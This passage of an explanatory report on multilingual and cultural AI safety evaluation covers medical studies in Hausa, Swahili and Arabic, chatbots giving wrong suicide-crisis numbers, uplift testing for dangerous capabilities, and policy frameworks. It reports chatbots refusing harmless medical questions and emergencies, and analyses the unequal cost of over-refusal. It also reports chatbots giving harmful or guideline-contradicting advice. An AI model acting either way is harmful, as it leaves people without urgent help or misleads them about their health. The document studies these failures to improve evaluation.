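The two figures for Hausa come from a disagreement about what counts as harm. The graders differed on 22 answers, nearly all unintelligible or evasive replies to emergencies. One grader counted these as harmful because they gave a person in danger no urgent advice, and the other did not. Agreement on harm, corrected for chance, was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then ruled that failing to give urgent advice is harmful in an emergency, but that unintelligible text elsewhere is not, which produced the 25% figure.

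The result for the commercial model is much less certain. It gave only four answers in each language, compared with 120 in total from the five small models, and the published averages imply that all of its answers were about tuberculosis. Even if about half of its answers in a language were harmful on average, a sample of four could contain none. The published averages also imply that the small models averaged about 0.05 in Hausa on tuberculosis alone, so the difference between 0.05 and 1.75 is still large. The study is good evidence against using these small models for medical advice in Hausa, but so few answers from one commercial model are weak evidence that leading models are safe.

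In *HealMed*, an LLM judge gave safety scores of 2 or lower out of 5 to 16.6% of free-text answers in Swahili and 22.5% in Zulu, averaged over ten models. But GPT-5.4's overall score was slightly higher in lower-resource languages (4.35) than in higher-resource ones (4.31).

Several studies find small or uncertain performance gaps between widely spoken languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o and a medical model on 4,917 cases in ten languages, including Turkish and Japanese. Its prompts came from templates and standard medical terms, so the results don't show how well the models understand a patient's own words. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found that chatbots were slightly more accurate on dental emergencies in English than in Arabic and Chinese.

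*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on questions about taking diabetes medicines during the fast. Advice was harmful or contradicted guidelines in 11 of 138 English answers (8.0%) and 19 of 138 Arabic ones (13.8%). The effect of language on safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). But with so few answers, the true increase in Arabic could be anywhere from zero to 13 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots are equally safe in both languages.

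A chatbot can also fail dangerously because of the user's country rather than their language. Researchers in Poland sent messages from a simulated suicidal user to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health, according to Scienceline (2026). Most gave emergency numbers for the United States, as Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports, and only just over half gave the right number even after the user stated a location. A fluent, sympathetic answer with the wrong number could still leave the user without help. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that newer chatbots are better at spotting suicide risk, but some answers still suggest seeking help while also including harmful material.

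Error rates on test questions don't show how often people encounter these errors. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or lower. The share of health conversations that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Across all four countries, high-risk health conversations made up about 1.7% of all conversations. More than half of the users in each country received at least one high-risk answer.

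When the judge was also given what users had revealed about themselves in earlier conversations, the high-risk share of health conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Exercise advice, for example, was rated much riskier when the judge had information about the user's medical conditions. A language model produced these ratings, and nobody checked whether the users came to harm. The study also had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show whether these users got worse advice than Americans would have. It does show that advice that looks dangerous is common in real use, at least among people recruited through an online work platform.

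Exposure figures can mislead because people avoid tools that work badly. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that African languages were almost absent from chatbot conversations, and that people in Africa and Asia used English more than their countries' English proficiency would suggest. Weighting languages by current use would make Hausa count for almost nothing, partly because chatbots have served its speakers poorly.

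Evaluators therefore have good reason to report both total harm and the risk to each user. Suppose people ask a system a million medical questions a month in English and 10,000 in Hausa, and its answers are dangerous 1% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Hausa. It then gives 10,000 dangerous answers in English and 2,500 in Hausa, so fixing the English answers would prevent more harm in total. But someone asking in Hausa faces 25 times the risk on each question, which a regulator could reasonably find unacceptable whatever the total.

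### Harms that outsiders miss

In the Singapore exercise, a grader needed to know local stereotypes to see why the names given to three prisoners were offensive. Judging medical advice can also require local knowledge. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* found that unsafe content in English answers mostly involved services that did not fit the local system, while answers in Traditional Chinese recommended unverified additional therapies. A doctor in London could probably spot an unproven therapy but might not notice that a service doesn't exist in Hong Kong.

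The useful statistic is the share of locally recognized harms that the standard test misses. If local reviewers find 60 harmful answers in a sample and the test's usual grader flags 38 of them, the test misses 22, or 37%. A second local reviewer should check the first reviewer's judgments, since participants and graders in the Singapore exercise often disagreed.

A test can also miss a harm because it has no questions about it. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health test translated from English may omit tuberculosis, which is common in India. Choi and colleagues found that harmful requests adapted to local settings succeeded more often than translated ones in 44 of 48 combinations of language and type of harm. For bias and hate, the increase was 24.4 points in Khmer, 20.8 in Korean and 5.6 in Japanese, so no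 single correction to a translated test's score would be right for all three languages.

### Capabilities that English tests miss

Tests for help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks are mostly in English, but some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these tests may therefore understate what a model can do. This is a problem even if the model refuses equally often in every language, because safeguards are supposed to contain the ability that the tests underestimate.

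No published study measures how large this effect is for dangerous knowledge. MultiLoKo tested harmless knowledge and found that models mostly answered questions about local topics better in the local language than in English. Recall of local facts may be a poor guide to laboratory skills, but the result shows that a model can fail to give an answer in English that it can give in another language.

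The Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model

Suppose people working in English succeed at a harmless stand-in task 50% of the time with a model and 45% with a search engine. In language B, the figures are 40% and 20%. The model looks more capable in English, but its uplift over search is only 5 points in English, compared with 20 in language B. For this reason, the Forum wants researchers to measure what people can find through web searches in each language.

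But that baseline can overstate the danger. If people in B can do as well as English speakers by translating English web pages, they already succeed 45% of the time without the model. Their best result with it is 50%, so the real uplift is 5 points. Researchers need to let participants use the translation tools that someone misusing the model would have.

Such tests are difficult to run. Each one needs people who know both the language and the weapon or attack in question. Export controls can limit who may read the questions, and every translator or translation service adds another way for dangerous details to leak. Developers usually keep the tests private, for good reason, but outsiders then can't check which languages the tests covered.

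### The unequal cost of refusing

Making a model more cautious in its weakest language harms ordinary speakers most. Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmless medical questions and 10 harmful requests a month in Swahili. A new filter blocks three of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless questions, so 500 harmless questions go unanswered. If the people who sent the three blocked requests can succeed in another language with equally weak safeguards, the filter has prevented almost no harm.

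The Hausa study counts refusals in emergencies as harmful for a similar reason. One of the small models, Gemma 2 9B, typically failed in Hausa by refusing. A test that rewarded refusal would have rated it safe, even when the user needed to be told to go to a hospital. Someone with a doctor nearby and plenty of websites in their own language loses less from a refusal than someone with neither.

Leading models now rarely refuse medical questions outright. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili, eight in Zulu and none of the 400 in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused none in any of the three languages. Models more often refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics, as the Korean results in ROK-FORTRESS showed. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) recommends testing for wrongly blocked content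 as carefully as for harmful content that gets through.

### How institutions draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, whose brief covers only weapons and advanced cyberattacks, treats language and culture as separate weaknesses. The language weakness is that rewording a request or switching languages changes the model's behavior, while the cultural weakness is that local institutions and norms change what is harmful. For example, an answer that carries little risk in most countries could be dangerous in one with weak controls on biological materials. The Forum recommends testing the two weaknesses separately and then together.

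Since nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It advises against a single aggregate score and asks for results by language, dialect, type of harm and testing method, along with how much the graders disagreed. The brief gives no figure for the minimum level, so two developers could both claim to meet it with very different models.

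The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at India's AI summit in February 2026, are broader and vaguer. Signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments covers evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), describes "efforts to ensure effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures" and collaboration on datasets and benchmarks.

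That wording is about quality more than safety. The commitment is also voluntary and lets companies choose their methods, so a company could help build a Hausa benchmark, score badly on it and still keep its promise. Bhatia and colleagues welcome it but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise, and they want companies to publish detailed results. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hopes the commitments will lead to binding international agreements.

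The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists poor performance in less common languages as a current limit of AI capabilities. It also lists misleading advice under malfunctions, one of its three categories of risk. Bad medical advice in Hausa could fall under either heading, depending on whether it is classified by its cause or its result.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. It requires data for training and testing high-risk systems to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system is intended to be used, but only as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health and safety. These requirements are from the version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026.

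The paragraph on setting doesn't mention language, but it would be hard for a developer to describe a clinic's setting without considering which languages its patients speak. The rule also concerns data, and suitable data alone would not prove that the system works well in that clinic. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about medicine may fall outside the high-risk category, although many of the failures described above involve that use.

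### Whether the term becomes too broad

One objection to treating cultural robustness as safety is that almost any mistake could then count as a safety issue. A developer could fix hundreds of errors about food and festivals and report a large gain in "cultural safety" without fixing dangerous medical answers. Regulators would also find it harder to justify blocking a release on safety grounds if those grounds included awkward greetings.

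The two conditions, serious harm and a path to it, resolve most of this objection. Awkward gift advice is a quality problem, but a wrong emergency number is a safety problem. Some errors can be either, depending on how the system is used. A stereotype in a short story may only offend, but the same stereotype in software that screens job applicants could keep thousands of people from getting jobs.

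Drawing the line too narrowly is also a risk, especially if the people drawing it all live in one country. They may dismiss a local insult as a matter of taste because they don't know it has led to violence. Mustafa and Wu found that only seven of 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of ten benchmarks of general ability. They chose the ten as examples of method, so the comparison may not be representative, but seven of 27 is low even without it. Local specialists should help decide which harms are serious, and a developer should then apply the same threshold everywhere.

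### Local norms that cause harm

A harder objection is that adapting to local norms can be harmful. Suppose a test for some country has 90 ordinary questions and 10 about events that its government forbids people to discuss. If the answer key follows local law, a model that answers all 100 accurately scores 90%, while one that answers the 90 accurately and declines the other 10 scores 100%. The test would count censorship as cultural robustness. A key based on custom could also reward discrimination, for example by accepting a rental advertisement that excludes a caste.

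A model can know a norm without enforcing it. For example, a model that doesn't know that posting about a censored event could lead to arrest puts the user in danger, but it can give that warning and still describe the event accurately. Likewise, it can explain how caste affects renting without helping a landlord exclude anyone. Evaluators can score separately whether a model knows a norm, warns the user about it and complies with it. When the norm is harmful, they can leave compliance out of any safety score.

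A government's rules may also differ from what local people want. When specialists in India chose which biases to test for in the Singapore exercise, they put caste first. Following their advice made the test stricter about discrimination. An evaluator who consults only officials, or only the majority, could miss the people a norm harms.

A standard can be called universal when it is really American. International human rights law is a starting point less tied to one country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, prohibits discrimination. It allows states to restrict expression only by law and only where necessary for certain aims, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. Countries can therefore have different hate speech laws within these limits. The treaty narrows the dispute over standards but does not settle it, because governments also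 cite public order to justify censorship.

Which standard has the better claim depends on the question:

| Matter | Better standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a dose from a patient's weight | Universal | The arithmetic is the same everywhere |
| Which drug to try first | Local | Drug resistance and supplies differ |
| Emergency numbers and legal deadlines | Local | Each state sets its own |
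| Whether a phrase is an insult | Local, including the people it targets | Its meaning depends on local history |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Universal minimum, stricter where materials are easier to get | The harm can cross borders |
| Denying someone work or housing because of caste, sex or ethnicity | Universal | The people harmed may have had no say in the norm |
| Accurate information that a government suppresses | Universal, with a warning about local law | Users need both the facts and the legal risk |

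Some cases don't fit either column well. Mocking a religion may be protected speech in one country and cause riots in another, and people within each country disagree about it. A better answer key can't settle that disagreement, but an evaluator can publish separate scores against the local rule and the human rights standard, so readers can easily identify a model that does well on only one.
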